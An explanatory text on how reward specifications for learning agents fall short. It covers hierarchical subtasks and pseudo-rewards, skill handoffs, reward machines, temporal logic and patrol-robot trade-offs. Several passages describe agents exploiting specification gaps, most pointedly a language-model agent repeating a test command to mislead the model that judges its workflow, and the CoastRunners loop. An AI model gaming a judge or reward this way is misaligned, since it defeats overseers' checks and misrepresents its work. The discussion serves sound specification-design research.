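The check can find only faults that appear in the trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set of trajectories, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. With the original coffee reward and its discount factor of 0.9, the check finds no fault if all the recordings come from a building without a vase. A person who wants coffee quickly would rank a 6-step delivery first, a 10-step delivery second and no delivery last. The reward ranks them the same way, so the coefficient is a perfect 1. If the recordings instead include a 6-step delivery that breaks a vase, the person might swap the first two, and the coefficient would drop to 0.33.

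## Specifications divided into subtasks

A designer who divides the coffee robot's errand into fetching a cup and carrying it to the office can specify each subtask separately. Each part then covers fewer steps, which makes it easier for the agent to learn and for the designer to check. But the designer also has to decide where the subtasks begin and end and how they fit together.

### Options and pseudo-rewards

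In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) formalised subtasks as options. An option consists of the states in which the agent may start it, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. One of their examples is an option for opening a door, which is available only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open.

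The agent then has two levels of policy. The high-level policy chooses an option, and that option's low-level policy chooses actions until the option ends. For the coffee robot, a single decision to fetch a cup can replace a long series of decisions about which way to step.

The low-level policies are hard to write by hand for realistic tasks. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (1999), Dietterich describes a method that learns them. For each subtask, the programmer writes a termination rule and a pseudo-reward, which applies only inside the subtask and scores each way it can end. Dietterich usually set the pseudo-reward to 0 for ending in a goal state and to a fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending anywhere else. The ordinary reward, for example −1 per move, still applies.

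The coffee robot's designer now has to choose the subtasks and write a rule for when each one ends. Fetching might end when the robot holds a full cup or when 20 steps have passed. The designer also has to specify which endings count as completing the subtask, so that running out of time is worth less than holding a cup. Some information has to pass from one subtask to the next, such as where the robot is and how long ago it poured the coffee. Even the 20-step limit requires a record of elapsed time, because Sutton and colleagues' basic termination condition depends only on the current state.

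Dividing the task lets the agent reuse what it learns. In Dietterich's main example, a taxi on a small grid has to pick up a passenger and drop them off. These two subtasks share a third, driving to a given place, which the agent has to learn only once. On the way to the passenger, the agent can also ignore the passenger's destination, so it has fewer situations to learn about.

### Best for each subtask, best for the whole

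Ignoring the destination is harmless for the taxi, but in other tasks the best way to complete one subtask depends on what comes next. Dietterich therefore distinguishes two standards of optimality. A policy is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best by that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of any subtasks it calls. A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy collects more of the overall reward.

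Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step and has to leave a room and then reach a goal. The near door is 3 steps away and 9 steps from the goal. The far door is 5 steps away and 4 steps from the goal. If the pseudo-reward is 0 at both doors, the subtask of leaving the room has a return of −3 through the near door and −5 through the far one. The recursively optimal policy therefore uses the near door and takes 12 steps to reach the goal, although the far door would have taken 9.

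The overall reward ranks the 9-step route first, so the division into subtasks created this gap. Dietterich, who uses a similar room, points out that the right pseudo-reward would remove it. The pseudo-reward for each door should equal the reward the robot can still collect after passing through it, which is −9 for the near door and −4 for the far one. Only the difference of 5 matters, so the designer can give the far door a bonus of 5 instead.

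The size of the bonus is as easy to get wrong as the penalty for breaking the vase. The table gives the total number of steps from three starting points:

| Steps to the near door / far door | Shortest total | No bonus | Bonus of 3 | Bonus of 5 | Bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 5 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 / 6 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 / 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

A designer who tests only the first starting point would find that any bonus above 2 works. If the goal then moves so that it is 4 steps from the near door and 9 from the far one, even the bonus of 5 is wrong, because from the first starting point it produces a 14-step route when a 7-step route exists.

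The designer can't write the correct pseudo-reward without knowing how much the rest of the task is worth from each door, which is what the agent was supposed to learn. Dietterich calls carefully defining termination rules and local rewards "an added burden on the programmer". Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin had proposed starting from guesses and correcting them after solving the task in 1995, but their method has to solve the whole task repeatedly.

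Other methods aim for hierarchical optimality by letting the rest of the task influence each subtask. The policy for leaving the room then depends on where the goal is, so the agent cannot reuse it when the goal moves. Dietterich prefers recursive optimality because reuse makes learning much faster. In a navigation task with 100 locations, his method learned roughly three times as fast as ordinary reinforcement learning, provided that each subtask ignored irrelevant parts of the state. Its final routes were about one step longer on average.

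Hierarchical optimality doesn't guarantee the best policy either, because the hierarchy may exclude it. If the only option for leaving the room is a fixed policy that goes to the nearest door, the 12-step route is the best the hierarchy allows.

### Endings that satisfy the rule

Dietterich reports that it was easy to make mistakes when defining how a subtask ends. In the two-room example, the subtask for the first room ends when the robot leaves it. A programmer might naturally write a similar rule for the second room, so that its subtask succeeds when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions, the nearest way to satisfy that rule is to go back through a door. The robot then moves back and forth between the rooms and never reaches the goal.

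Counting only the goal as success in the second room prevents the loop, but Dietterich warns that such bugs can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks. In a maze of hallways and intersections, one subtask was to get out of a hallway. The robot could do this most easily by taking one step back into the intersection it had just left, so Dietterich had to require that it exit at a different intersection.

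In both cases, the low-level policy is optimal under the rule as written. The specification gap is inside a subtask, and it comes from a condition that a designer looking only at the whole task would never have written.

Rewards for intermediate steps can create the same problem for language-model agents. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) rewards agents for following a workflow as well as for solving the task. One requirement is to repeatedly attempt a fix and test it. An agent could run the same test command several times to mislead the language model that judges this requirement. The remedy was a set of programmed checks for such habits, though someone still has to list the habits to check for. The checks can only subtract reward, so the agent cannot gain any by exploiting them.

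### Conditions that belong to no single subtask

Suppose the robot in the two-door room has just filled a cup with coffee that stays hot for 10 steps, and the designer wants the coffee to be hot on arrival. The 9-step route through the far door meets this requirement, but the coffee would cool before the robot finished the 12-step route through the near door.

The condition is difficult to attach to the subtask of leaving the room. Testing the temperature at the door does not help, because the coffee is still hot at either door. A time limit does not help either, because any limit that allows 5 steps to the far door also allows 3 steps to the near one. Attaching the condition to the subtask of carrying the coffee to the office is too late. If the robot leaves by the near door, it has 9 steps to go and the coffee will be hot for only 7 more, so even the best carrying policy delivers it cold.

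The designer could add a penalty for cold coffee to the overall reward. The penalty arrives after the robot has left the room, so it does not affect the policy for leaving. It does affect the high-level policy, but that policy has no alternative to choose if there is only one subtask for leaving the room. With a separate subtask for each door, the high-level policy can learn to choose the far one. Dietterich similarly suggests that programmers who want to compare a few pseudo-rewards define several versions of the subtask and let the algorithm choose among them. To define a subtask for each door, the coffee robot's designer must already have noticed that the choice of door affects the coffee's temperature.

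When a robot chains separately trained skills, one skill can similarly end in a state from which the next one fails. In one example from *MobiAgent* (2026), a robot had to pick a can off the floor and drop it into a bin it was carrying. It grasped the can but finished with its arm raised and turned away from the bin. The placing skill started from that pose and could not bring the can over the opening. The system had accepted the grasp because it checked each subtask only against that subtask's own goal.

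*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) suggests a stricter test. A skill would count as finished only if

φ ∧ ρ

where φ is the skill's own completion condition, ρ is the condition that the next skill can start from the resulting state, and ∧ means "and". This would have rejected the raised arm, but ρ depends on both skills. Ten skills that can follow one another in any order form 90 ordered pairs, each of which may need its own condition. The test for completing a skill also stops being independent of what comes next, which was the property that made subtasks easy to reuse.

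Other remedies do not change the completion test. *MobiAgent* proposes inserting a movement that resets the arm, or training each skill from more varied starting states. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) uses a monitor to detect when a skill has stalled and a separate learned skill to put the scene back in order.

*Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) measured how much the handover between subtasks matters. When a robot policy received a single instruction covering 6 to 18 subtasks, it completed an average of 0.93 subtasks in a row. The researchers then added a system that judges when a subtask is finished and locates the relevant objects again before starting the next. With the same underlying policy, the average rose to 3.60, still well short of the 6 subtasks in the shortest instruction.

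### Separate rewards for each level

A division into subtasks can also express preferences that a single reward cannot. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, add a designed reward at each level:

low-level reward = r_p(s, o, a) + r̃_L(s, o, a)

high-level reward = r_opt(s, o) + r̃_H(o⁻, s, o)

Here s is the state, a the action, o the current option and o⁻ the previous one. The pseudo-reward is r_p, and r_opt is the task reward the agent is expected to collect while the option runs. The designed reward r̃_L can penalise an action during one subtask and allow it during another, and the designed reward r̃_H can favour a subtask based on the one before it.

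Qian and colleagues prove that a flat reward, which depends only on the state and the action, cannot express every such preference. Suppose a robot delivers food and medical supplies, and the designer wants it to deliver the same type as last time while any remain. After it has delivered one of each, the robot may be in the same state whichever it delivered last. A flat reward has to favour the same next action in both cases, although the designer wants different ones. Since any flat reward can be written in the two-level form, that form is strictly more expressive.

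The proof depends on the state leaving out the last delivery. If the programmer added it, a flat reward could express this preference too. The two-level reward includes the previous subtask automatically, but only that one, so a preference about the delivery before last would still require adding information to the state. An automaton can keep a longer record in its own state, so it offers another way to specify the order of subtasks.

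Qian and colleagues tested whether a language model, GPT-4o, wrote better reward code in the two-level form. They gave the model a description of each task and of how the agent should carry it out. In Rescue World, a robot has to deliver supplies, finishing one type before starting the other, and avoid hazardous zones while carrying them. In iTHOR, a simulated household, the agent moves apples and eggs to a sink, and should alternate between them and keep away from a stool when handling an egg. In Kitchen, the agent makes a salad and should chop the vegetables in a given order.

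The model wrote 24 candidate rewards of each form for each environment. The table gives the percentage of trained policies with the highest possible score for following the preferred order, counting only policies that completed the task:

| Environment | Flat reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 12.50% | 76.92% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 87.50% |
| Kitchen | 10.00% | 92.86% |

These percentages are based on few policies. With at most 24 candidates, 76.92 per cent must be 10 out of 13, and 92.86 per cent must be 13 out of 14. The percentages therefore leave out nearly half of the two-level candidates in these two environments, because their code was faulty or the agent did not complete the task. Of all 24 candidates, 42 per cent succeeded in Rescue World and 54 per cent in Kitchen. The two-level rewards still have a clear advantage, since only one flat reward in Kitchen produced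 the right chopping order.

Thirty people also watched videos of the agents, without knowing which kind of reward each agent was trained with, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each one followed the written preferences. For delivering one type of supply at a time, agents trained with two-level rewards averaged 4.76 and those trained with flat rewards averaged 2.42. For the chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. Ratings for avoiding hazardous zones were similar, because a flat reward can already depend on whether the robot is carrying something.

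The participants judged each video against the written preferences, so the ratings show that the agents followed those preferences but not whether the preferences were complete. If the preferences had not mentioned a vase, an agent that broke it could still have scored 5.

### What people still had to write

Qian and colleagues supplied the options, the task rewards and the pseudo-rewards before the language model wrote any rewards. In Rescue World, for example, the agent earned 30 for each delivery and lost 1 per step. The researchers also set the thresholds for deciding whether a policy had completed its subtasks and the whole task. In Kitchen, the low-level policies were fixed programs that came with the environment, so the agent learned only the order in which to use them.

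The prompts for two-level rewards already divided the preferences into those about choosing subtasks and those about carrying them out, so the language model did not have to find the hierarchy itself. Qian and colleagues list finding the hierarchy as an open problem. The prompts for flat rewards combined the preferences in one description and left out the options. For iTHOR, the researchers also had to tell the model how long the options usually last, because they had found that the preference for alternating items was very sensitive to the scale of the reward.

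The researchers also wrote the measures of alignment by hand, and one measure had a gap. It penalised agents for getting too close to the stool but not for taking unnecessary detours. In iTHOR, every agent trained with a flat reward written by an expert got the highest possible score for avoiding the stool, although these agents avoided it all the time and the preference applied only to eggs.

The expert-written rewards also help explain why the two-level form did better. In Rescue World and iTHOR, no agent trained with an expert's flat reward fully followed the preferred order, while every agent trained with an expert's two-level reward did. In Kitchen, both kinds of expert reward worked every time, because the state shows which vegetables the agent has already chopped. The language model struggled with flat rewards there because it had to work out what the agent was doing from coordinates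 and individual movements. With options, it could refer directly to "chop onion".

### Wrong subgoals

An option called "chop onion" helps only if chopping an onion is part of the task. In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) tested the effect of wrong subgoals in TextCraft, a text game based on Minecraft. The agent must craft an item through several intermediate steps, for example by collecting logs, making them into planks and using the planks to make a trapdoor. The game rewards only the final item.

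A language model studied 50 example games and wrote one program that divides a game into subgoals and another that checks whether the agent has reached them. Lu and colleagues then trained two small neural networks. One, called the manager, proposes subgoals, and the other, called the employee, tries to reach them. They compared several variants:

| Subgoals | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Written by hand | 0.58 |
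| Written by the language model | 0.56 |
| None | 0.28 |
| Correct, but in a fixed order without a manager | 0.24 |
| Language model's, with 25% of item names swapped | 0.09 |
| Language model's, with all item names swapped | 0.02 |

Good subgoals doubled the success rate, but swapping a quarter of the item names lowered it below the rate with no subgoals. Training the manager further on the final goal did not fix this. Subgoals from the language model worked almost as well as the hand-written ones, though they were harder to interpret.

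Random swaps are more severe errors than most human mistakes. A designer might ask for too few planks, but would rarely ask for sand instead of planks. The employee also reached only 29 per cent of its subgoals when a quarter of the names were wrong. The low success rate therefore reflects both misleading subgoals and the employee's frequent failure to reach them, so it does not measure how often agents exploit wrong subgoals.

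The fixed sequence failed for a different reason. Its subgoals came from successful games, so an agent that reached each of them in turn would have made the final item. But when the employee missed one, there was no manager to propose another. Small failure rates also compound, so eight independent subtasks that each succeed 90 per cent of the time all succeed in only 43 per cent of attempts. Lu and colleagues found that the employee failed most often when it started with an unfamiliar collection of items, usually because of mistakes in earlier subgoals.

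### Repeated rewards and side effects

Subtasks can close one of the loopholes that shaping rewards create. Suppose a flat reward includes 0.5 each time the robot picks up a full cup. The robot can collect the 0.5 repeatedly by putting the cup down and picking it up again. If the 0.5 is a pseudo-reward for the fetching subtask, it affects only how the robot learns to fetch. The high-level policy is still trained only on the task reward, so fetching twice adds nothing to its return. Within the subtask, a bonus for each step towards the coffee machine can still create a loop, in which the robot repeatedly steps away and back to collect it.

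Dividing the task makes the vase no safer, because neither subtask's specification includes it. A designer who knows about the vase can add a penalty to the low-level reward for every subtask, or only to the one for carrying, but could also have added a penalty to a single reward for the whole task.

Some hierarchical planners do check for side effects. In *LODGE* (Kienle, Arenz and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes high-level actions, states the conditions and effects of each, and breaks them down into smaller actions. The system then compares the effects of the high-level action with the combined effects of the smaller ones. For example, the stated effect of "pick up object" may be only that the robot has grasped the object, while the smaller actions also close the gripper and open a drawer. *LODGE* calls the open drawer a side effect because the high-level action does not mention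 the drawer. It calls the closed gripper an overshoot.

Either mismatch can invalidate the rest of the plan. If the next high-level action requires an open gripper, the plan looks valid at the upper level but fails when the robot carries it out. The system therefore asks the language model to correct the stated effects of the high-level action. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, corrected overshoots well but had difficulty with side effects, because correcting them meant adding the drawer to an action that had not referred to it.

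With GPT-4.1 mini, Kienle and colleagues' system solved 20 of 21 logistics tasks and 13 of 24 household tasks. A simpler planner with the same language model and simulator feedback solved 17 logistics tasks and 13 household tasks. Checking effects across levels therefore brought no visible gain on the household tasks, although Kienle and colleagues' system also built a reusable description of the environment.

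The correction makes the plan match what happens, but does not check whether the designer would accept the outcome. The description of "pick up object" now includes opening the drawer, and the planner can continue with the drawer open. It would do the same with a broken vase unless the goal or the conditions of a later action required the vase to be intact. The simulator also checks only properties that people defined in advance, so if none of them covers broken objects, the system finds no mismatch when the robot breaks the vase.

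## Reward machines and temporal logic

A reward on single transitions can express a preference about the past only if the state records the relevant history. Qian and colleagues' delivery robot had this problem because its state did not record which supplies it had delivered last. Researchers brought automata and temporal logic into reinforcement learning largely to specify tasks that depend on history.

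### What a reward on single transitions cannot express

Designers can often add a missing fact to the state, but it isn't always obvious that one is missing. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that even when a designer knows which policies are acceptable, there may be no Markov reward (one that depends only on the current transition) that makes exactly those policies optimal. This happens, for example, when the task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is, on a grid where the state is just the robot's position.

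A smaller case of the kind they describe shows why. Suppose a robot alternates forever between rooms A and B, starting in A, and reports from each on radio channel 1 or 2. The designer wants it to use a different channel in each room and doesn't care which is which. The policy "1 in A, 2 in B" must beat "2 in A, 2 in B", and since these differ only in room A, channel 1 must earn more than channel 2 there. But "2 in A, 1 in B" must also beat "1 in A, 1 in B", which requires channel 2 to earn more than channel 1 in room A, so no assignment of rewards to rooms and channels satisfies both conditions.

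Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a few states and actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a reward if one exists, but it needs a complete model of the environment. Even with complete models, a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

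Penalties can fail for a related reason. In an example from Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, an agent has two ways to reach a goal. The first always passes through a bad state for one step. The second avoids it with probability 1 − p, but otherwise leaves the agent stuck in a bad state forever. The designer wants the best chance of reaching the goal without touching a bad state even once, so the second way is always better. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, the returns are

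first way: 0.8 − r

second way: 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr

where 5 is the discounted number of steps that a stuck agent spends in the bad state. The second way wins only if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. When p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. When p is 0.3, no penalty works, because raising r hurts the second way more than the first. The return adds up encounters with bad states, while the designer cares only whether there was one.

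One bit of memory solves this. If the agent remembers whether it has touched a bad state, the designer can give the reward of 1 only when the agent arrives without having touched one. The first way then earns 0 and the second earns 0.8(1 − p), which is higher for every p below 1.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when preferences over histories need no such memory. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about time. Together, these are equivalent to being able to write the value u of any history as

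u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where t is the first transition and h is everything after it. The discount γ(t) may vary with the transition, which the usual fixed γ doesn't allow. The equation implies that what happened first can never reverse the order of two continuations. In the radio task it does reverse them, since the better channel in room B depends on the one the robot used in room A. Adding that channel to the state repairs the problem. Memory does not fix everything, though. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on expected totals, as in constrained reinforcement learning, can violate two of the standard axioms.

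If the state records whether the vase on the coffee robot's route is whole, a Markov reward can penalise breaking it, and a missing penalty is the designer's omission. A more expressive form of specification lets a designer write more kinds of conditions, but it doesn't supply a condition the designer never thought of. To tell an omission from a limit of the form, one can show the designer the bad behaviour and ask for a correction in the same form. If the designer can write one, the fault was an omission.

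No form of specification expresses everything and remains practical. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and found that reward machines and linear temporal logic can each express orderings of policies that the other cannot. A run either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so in an environment without randomness a formula can sort fixed policies into only two classes. It cannot rank a 6-step delivery above a 10-step one and both above no delivery, which a discounted reward can do. But formulas can separate policies that discounted rewards score almost equally. A guard who leaves a post with probability 0.001 at each step will eventually leave it, so the guard has no chance of satisfying "always at the post", yet the guard's discounted return may be close to that of one who never leaves. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive forms on their list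 are intractable to optimise in general.

### Building a reward machine

A reward machine is a finite automaton that runs alongside the environment. One of its states is the starting state, and usually some states end the task. At each step, it reads which events have just occurred, moves to a new state by a fixed rule and gives a reward. A separate program, the labelling function, identifies these events from each transition in the environment.

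For "coffee, then office, never the vase", the designer needs the events *coffee*, *office* and *vase*, which occur when the robot steps on the corresponding square. The machine starts in state u₀, meaning that the robot has no coffee yet, and state u₁ means that it has. The version below follows the one that Toro Icarte and colleagues draw for their office grid:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
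|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | vase | end | 0 |
| u₀ | office, or no event | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | office | end | 1 |
| u₁ | vase | end | 0 |
| u₁ | coffee, or no event | u₁ | 0 |

Suppose the robot takes the 6-step route, picks up coffee on step 2 and steps on the vase on step 4. The machine stays in u₀ on step 1, moves to u₁ on step 2, stays there on step 3 and ends the episode on step 4 with a reward of 0. The robot never delivers the coffee, and its return is 0.

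On the careful route, the robot picks up coffee on step 5 and reaches the office on step 10. The machine is in u₀ for the first four steps and moves to u₁ on the fifth. On the tenth it ends the episode with a reward of 1, which discounts to 0.9⁹ = 0.387 at the original discount factor. If the robot had walked through the office on step 3, before fetching the coffee, the machine would have stayed in u₀ and given no reward.

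If the state is only the agent's position, this reward depends on history, since the same step into the office earns 1 on one occasion and 0 on another. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms do not allow for that. Giving the agent the machine's state u as well as the environment's state s solves this, because the agent then learns a policy for pairs ⟨s, u⟩. A building of 100 squares has 200 such pairs. On the square outside the office, the best action is to head for the coffee machine in u₀ and to enter the office in u₁. The environment's state changes with the same probabilities as before, and the machine's state follows from the table. The pair therefore contains everything needed to predict the next pair and the reward, so the task is a Markov decision process again. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that any policy for the pairs has the same expected return in both descriptions.

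The radio task becomes easy too. The machine needs a state for each channel the robot might have used last, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the next report uses the other channel. But a machine has finitely many states, so it can't count without limit. It can count to ten by having a state for each number, but it can't reward a robot for making exactly as many deliveries as there have been orders if the number of orders has no upper bound.

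### From a formula to a reward

A designer can also write a formula and let a program build the automaton. Linear temporal logic, which computer scientists first used for checking that systems behave correctly, adds a few operators to ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). G means "always" and F means "eventually". The formula a U b, "a until b", requires b to happen at some point and a to hold at every step before then. Littman and colleagues show that the logic fits many standard tasks:

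| Task | Formula |
|---|---|
| Keep a pole balanced on a moving cart | G upright |
| Get a weak car to the top of a hill | F top |
| Swing a pendulum up and hold it there | F G upright |
| Pick up a taxi passenger, then deliver them | F (picked up ∧ F delivered) |
| Reach a goal without touching a bad square | ¬bad U goal |

The coffee task becomes

¬vase U (coffee ∧ (¬vase U office))

One can turn this into an automaton by tracking what remains to be satisfied. At the start, the whole formula remains. Once the robot has coffee, only "¬vase U office" remains. When it reaches the office, the formula is true. If it hits the vase before then, no later behaviour can make the formula true. These cases correspond to the two running states and two endings in the table above. The last step is to assign a reward of 1 to the successful ending and 0 to everything else.

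Small differences in wording matter. With "until", a robot that delivers the coffee and breaks the vase on the way back has satisfied the formula. To rule that out, the designer could write

G ¬vase ∧ F (coffee ∧ F office)

and let the episode continue after the delivery. The new formula never becomes certain to be true, because the robot can still break the vase at any later step.

### What the structure makes easier

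The coffee machine is easier to check than a reward that is a weighted sum of terms. A reader can see from its six rows that walking over the vase never earns a reward. The designer also doesn't have to find a large enough vase penalty for each building, because the 10-step delivery has a higher return than breaking the vase at any positive discount factor. The same machine works in another building if its labelling function outputs the same events there. Littman and colleagues mainly aim for this kind of reuse, and they compare a specification to a program that should run correctly on any input.

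The agent can also use the machine's structure to learn faster. If it enters the office before it has coffee, an ordinary algorithm learns only that this earns nothing. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method computes, after every step, how each state of the machine would have responded to the same event. In u₁, that step would have earned 1, so the agent learns how to finish the delivery before it has ever found the coffee. With a standard algorithm that keeps a table of values, this method still converges to an optimal policy.

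A second method learns a separate option for each move between machine states. It can be very quick, but may settle on a worse policy because it learns each option without accounting for what comes next. For example, the coffee option goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another is on a shorter route to the office. The same fault made a robot leave a room by the wrong door.

### What the designer still chooses

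Every row of the coffee machine records a decision by the designer. The designer made *vase* an event that ends the task, gave no reward for fetching coffee by itself, and gave a reward of 1 for a delivery. If *vase* is missing from the list of events, the vase has no effect on the machine, however carefully the designer has drawn the rest, and the 6-step route is best again.

Someone must also specify how to detect each event in the environment. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) report in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages use labelling functions that people wrote with access to the simulator. They instead trained a classifier on recordings labelled with the properties that hold at each moment. In a grid world of coloured shapes and in a simulated robotics task, the agent could then learn tasks from their reward machines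 alone, including behaviours that never appeared in the recordings. This removes the need to write a detector for each event, but people still choose the vocabulary. In the grid world, it consisted of three colours and two shapes, so it could not express a task that depended on anything else. Labels can also be wrong, and a formula can be true for reasons its author never intended.

The discount factor is part of the specification, but it is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the drawing of the machine. Suppose the 10-step route passes so close to the vase that the robot breaks it one time in a hundred, while a 12-step route is safe. At γ = 0.9, the closer route has an expected return of 0.99 × 0.9⁹ = 0.384, and the safe one has 0.9¹¹ = 0.314. The robot takes the closer route, and would do so for any risk below 19 per cent, even though the designer wrote "never the vase".

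Without discounting, the expected return would equal the probability of a clean delivery, so the robot would take the safe route, but it would have no incentive to deliver quickly.

### A patrol robot that gambles

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes an endless task in which this trade-off is severe. A robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, A, B, C and D, and a reward machine tracks its progress and rewards each completed round. A hanging electrical wire blocks the way between A and B. The robot can reach B through D and C and return the same way, or it can try to fix the wire, with a 1 in 5 chance of damage that puts it out of service. If the repair works, the robot can walk in a simple loop from then on.

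They give no path lengths, so the following numbers are illustrative. Let a safe round take 40 steps and a round after the repair take 20. The machine gives a reward of 1 on the step after each completed round, γ is 0.99, and the repair itself takes no time. The returns are

safe plan: 0.99⁴⁰ / (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) = 2.02

risky plan: 0.8 × 0.99²⁰ / (1 − 0.99²⁰) = 0.8 × 4.49 = 3.59

The robot therefore tries the repair. It would still do so at a 50 per cent chance of damage, since the two plans break even at 55 per cent. The reward machine tracks the rooms correctly, and the robot earns the most reward by risking the damage.

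Changing the discount factor cannot help. When the rounds are half as long, the safe plan is worth less than half as much as a successful repair for any γ below 1. It could be worth more than attempting a repair only if repairs failed more than half the time.

Whether this behaviour counts as a specification gap depends on what the designer wants. Someone who needs the patrol for one evening and has a spare robot might approve of the repair. Hahn and colleagues assume a designer who wants the patrol to continue indefinitely, for whom a plan that stops it forever one time in five is clearly worse. The reward machine as written cannot reflect this preference, because the expected reward can be high even when the probability of getting any reward is not.

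Automatic translations from logic have had the same problem. In 2014, Dorsa Sadigh and others turned temporal-logic formulas into discounted rewards, hoping that maximising the reward would also maximise the chance of satisfying the formula. Hahn and others later found a counterexample, which the patrol robot example adapts. A designer can write the right formula and still get the wrong behaviour if the translation into reward changes what the agent maximises.

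The designer could add a penalty for damage. If the damage happened on the first step, the penalty would have to be above (3.59 − 2.02) / 0.2, or about 7.9. But the patrol machine has no event for damage, so the designer would have to add one, and would again be choosing a weight that depends on the building.

### Putting satisfaction before reward

Hahn and colleagues propose separating requirements from preferences with an omega-regular reward machine, a reward machine in which the designer also marks certain transitions as accepting. A run satisfies the requirement if accepting transitions occur infinitely often ("omega" refers to infinite sequences). The agent must first maximise the probability of satisfying the requirement, and may use the discounted reward only to choose among policies that achieve this maximum.

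For the patrol, the designer marks the transition that completes a round. The safe plan satisfies the requirement with probability 1 and the risky plan with probability 0.8, so the safe plan ranks higher regardless of the discount factor. In the experiment, the robot learned to patrol while avoiding the wire. The designer can still use rewards for milder preferences, such as collecting the mail before the coffee so that the coffee stays hot.

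Standard algorithms maximise a single number, though, so the two aims have to become one again before training. The translation splits each run into two phases. In the first, the agent collects its ordinary rewards, and at each step there is a small chance that the second phase begins. In the second phase, only accepting transitions count. Each has a chance of ending the run with a payment of f, and if that chance is small enough, the agent can expect to collect the payment only if accepting transitions keep occurring. The value of a plan is then roughly

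discounted reward + f × probability of satisfying the requirement

Hahn and colleagues prove that the requirement takes priority if f is large enough, but how large depends on the environment. With the illustrative numbers, the safe plan is worth about 2.02 + f and the risky one 3.59 + 0.8f, so f has to be above 7.9, the same as the penalty for damage. If repairs failed only 1 time in 50, f would have to be above 119. A designer who doesn't know the risk can't tell whether f is large enough. The experiments used values from 10 to 500, and the researchers checked the learned policies against exact calculations. Those calculations used a full model of each environment, which a designer often doesn't have.

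Giving the requirement priority also does not prevent delay. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays on its charger, and must patrol infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying on the charger forever would earn 100. The robot can get within 1 of that total by staying for the first 459 steps and patrolling as required from then on. Waiting longer before patrolling would always earn more, so no policy is best. Hahn and colleagues prove this with a similar example.

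This weakens one of their suggestions, an omega-regular reward machine for CoastRunners, the boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon to collect points instead of finishing. The machine would require the boat to finish the race eventually and would use the points as the reward. But a boat that circles the lagoon for an hour before finishing satisfies this requirement and earns more points than one that races. The designer would also have to set a deadline.

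### What finite experience can guarantee

Deadlines also matter for learning. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which temporal-logic formulas an agent can learn to satisfy with a guarantee. The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's chance of satisfying the formula must be within ε of the best possible. The number of steps of experience needed may grow as the environment gets larger and as ε and δ get smaller, but it must not depend on the environment's unknown probabilities.

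"On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives" proves that an algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy with high probability from a bounded number of samples only if the truth of the task formula is settled within a fixed number of steps. "Get coffee within 20 steps" meets this condition. "Eventually get coffee" does not, because a robot without coffee after a million steps might still get some. "Never break the vase" also fails, because an intact vase might still break later.

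The argument uses two environments, in each of which the agent starts in a waiting state with two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p, and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. In the second environment, the actions are swapped. An agent that always chooses the correct action will eventually reach the goal, and one that always chooses the other never will. But until the agent has left the waiting state, it has no evidence about which action is correct.

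In N attempts, the chance of leaving at least once is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, 10,000 attempts give a chance of about 1 per cent. For any N, some environments have a p so small that the agent almost certainly learns nothing. To be right 90 per cent of the time, the agent needs at least about 1,600 attempts when p is one in a thousand, and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on such environments and found that the algorithms needed far more experience as p fell.

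Discounted rewards avoid this problem by making it unimportant. With γ = 0.99 and p at one in a million, even the correct action has an expected return of only about 0.0001, so an agent that guesses wrong loses almost no discounted return. Discounted rewards are learnable because they give little weight to the distant future, which is also why the patrol robot gambled. The negative result extends to omega-regular reward machines, because such a machine with all rewards set to 0 is purely a requirement about infinite runs.

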